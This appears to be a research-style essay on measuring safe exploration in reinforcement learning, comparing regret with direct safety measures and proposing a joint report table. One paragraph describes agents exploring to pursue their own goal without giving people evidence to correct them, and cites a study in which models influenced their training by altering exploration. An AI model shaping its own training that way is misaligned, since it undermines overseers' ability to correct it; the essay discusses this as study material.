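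This is a sound objection to regret, but it applies just as much to entropy, state coverage and total safety cost, because they don't distinguish one patient's harm from another's either. Designers could also address it within the reward, by including each person's accumulated harm in the state and making the penalty rise steeply as that harm grows.

A simpler remedy is to set a separate limit for each group of people in a constrained MDP. Suppose two hospital wards each have a limit of 1 per episode, and in every episode the agent's costs are 2 in the first ward and 0 in the second. The total meets a combined limit of 2, but the first ward is always over its own limit. Both measures used by Efroni and colleagues take the largest violation across the limits instead of the sum, so good treatment in one ward can't offset harm in the other. However, the designers must choose the groups in advance,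 and they can't reliably estimate an expected cost for a patient whom the agent treats only once.

### Exploration after deployment

An agent with low regret on every problem never stops trying worse actions. Suppose Thompson sampling has run for a million trial rounds on two treatments that succeed 85% and 80% of the time, and a hospital then adopts it. About 76 of the next million patients will still get the worse treatment. This adds only 3.8 to regret, but those patients may not know they are part of an experiment.

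Some exploration after deployment is good practice. Hubinger's post *Exploring safe exploration* uses Rohin Shah's distinction between within-episode and across-episode exploration. Within-episode exploration helps the agent in the current episode, as when a delivery robot checks for traffic before it crosses a road. Across-episode exploration gathers information for later episodes, as when the robot tries an unfamiliar shortcut that might save time tomorrow. If the check and the shortcut each add ten seconds to a delivery, they increase regret by the same amount.

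The reward for the current episode already encourages exploration within that episode. Designers have to encourage across-episode exploration explicitly, and it can reduce the current reward. Hubinger therefore sees safe exploration research mainly as an effort to make across-episode exploration less harmful. This matters most when an agent is learning in the real world.

Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, replied under the name Aray that episodes will probably become obsolete, since humans learn without them, and that the two kinds of exploration will then merge. Shah answered that one could still ask whether the training process rewards a particular act of exploration. Engineers could similarly ask whether a deployed robot's action could have helped it before the delivery ended. They can check this from a record of the robot's actions, but not from its regret.

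Hubinger adds that an agent with its own goal will explore to pursue that goal, and won't necessarily give people the evidence they need to correct the agent. Language models also shape their own training data through what they try. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that specially prepared models could influence the outcome of their training by changing how they explored.

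### The case for regret

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that safe exploration needs no separate goal, because an algorithm with low regret has to avoid any catastrophe bad enough to dominate total regret. The argument holds if the reward includes the catastrophe and researchers can calculate expected regret. In practice, they estimate it from tests, which can miss a rare catastrophe, such as one caused by the reckless agent. If engineers know which action carries the risk, they can count how often the agent takes it, even when nothing goes wrong.

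Putting harms into the reward has another limitation, which better knowledge of the right penalty would not remove. In the delivery example, the fast route is best if the penalty per unit of cost is below 2, and the slow route is best if it is above 2. At exactly 2, the routes are tied, so the robot has no reason to prefer the coin toss that meets the limit over always taking the fast route. But if the designers do consider one unit of cost as bad as losing two units of reward, they don't need a limit, and regret measures what they care about.

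Using a single score also makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. If a researcher calculates ten independent measures of exploration, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. In the *CRAX* results, a supporter of P3O could quote its rewards and a supporter of PPO-Lagrangian its safety record. Regret gives fewer opportunities for this, although the reward scale, the comparator and the length of the run can still be chosen to flatter an agent. Researchers can avoid the problem with either kind of measure by announcing their choices before the test.

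A more serious difficulty is that direct measures need a standard of good exploration. Visiting 90% of all states may be excellent in a simulator but alarming in a hospital. Low safety costs aren't enough either, because an agent can achieve them without doing anything useful. On Safety Gym's four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by only about 2% of the amount that PPO's did, but their average return was zero, a failure that measuring regret would have revealed.

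Regret can help prevent some unsafe behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn the wrong goal because it usually leads to the same behaviour as the right one. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Regret here is how far a finished policy's return falls short of the best possible return in a given maze, and it excludes losses during training.

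Suppose the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes, and finding it is worth 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses only 0.01 on average, so a training method that accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best may accept this one. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after deployment, the mouse will lose 0.9 on average. Minimax regret instead scores a policy by its loss in its worst maze, which is 1 for the corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the best by this standard loses at most 0.02 on average, whatever mix of those mazes it later faces.

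In experiments on simulated grids, training methods that search for high-regret levels were less likely to produce the wrong goal than training on a fixed random mix of levels, but they did not always prevent it. The proof also assumes that the designers can train the agent in the unusual mazes and that the reward is correct there.

### Reporting regret and exploration together

A joint report would include regret, to judge whether the exploration was worth the reward given up, and separate entries for what the agent did and whom it harmed. The table shows such a report for two hypothetical robots that have each made 1,000 deliveries in ten streets. It lists the safety costs that actually occurred, and the limit is 1 per delivery.

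| | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 50 | 50 |
| Total safety cost | 400 | 400 |
| Total cost above the limit | 0 | 300 |
| Highest cost of a single delivery | 1 | 4 |
| Cost to the worst-affected street | 40 | 400 |
| Untested routes tried in the last 100 deliveries | 0 | 10 |

Robot 1 caused a loss of 1 on each of 400 deliveries, spread evenly over the ten streets. Robot 2 caused a loss of 4 on each of 100 deliveries, all on the same street, and it is still trying new routes.

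The report would also have to state the reward function and the comparator, since the regret of 50 is hard to interpret without them. It should give results for several runs, including the worst, and separate costs during training from costs in later tests. It could also include the exploration gap or the error in the robot's estimates for each route, to show whether the exploration achieved anything.

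The engineers should decide before the test which entries to include and what values they would accept. This matters most for the last row, where zero isn't always the best result. If roadworks make the usual routes dangerous, a robot that has stopped trying new routes may never find a safer one.
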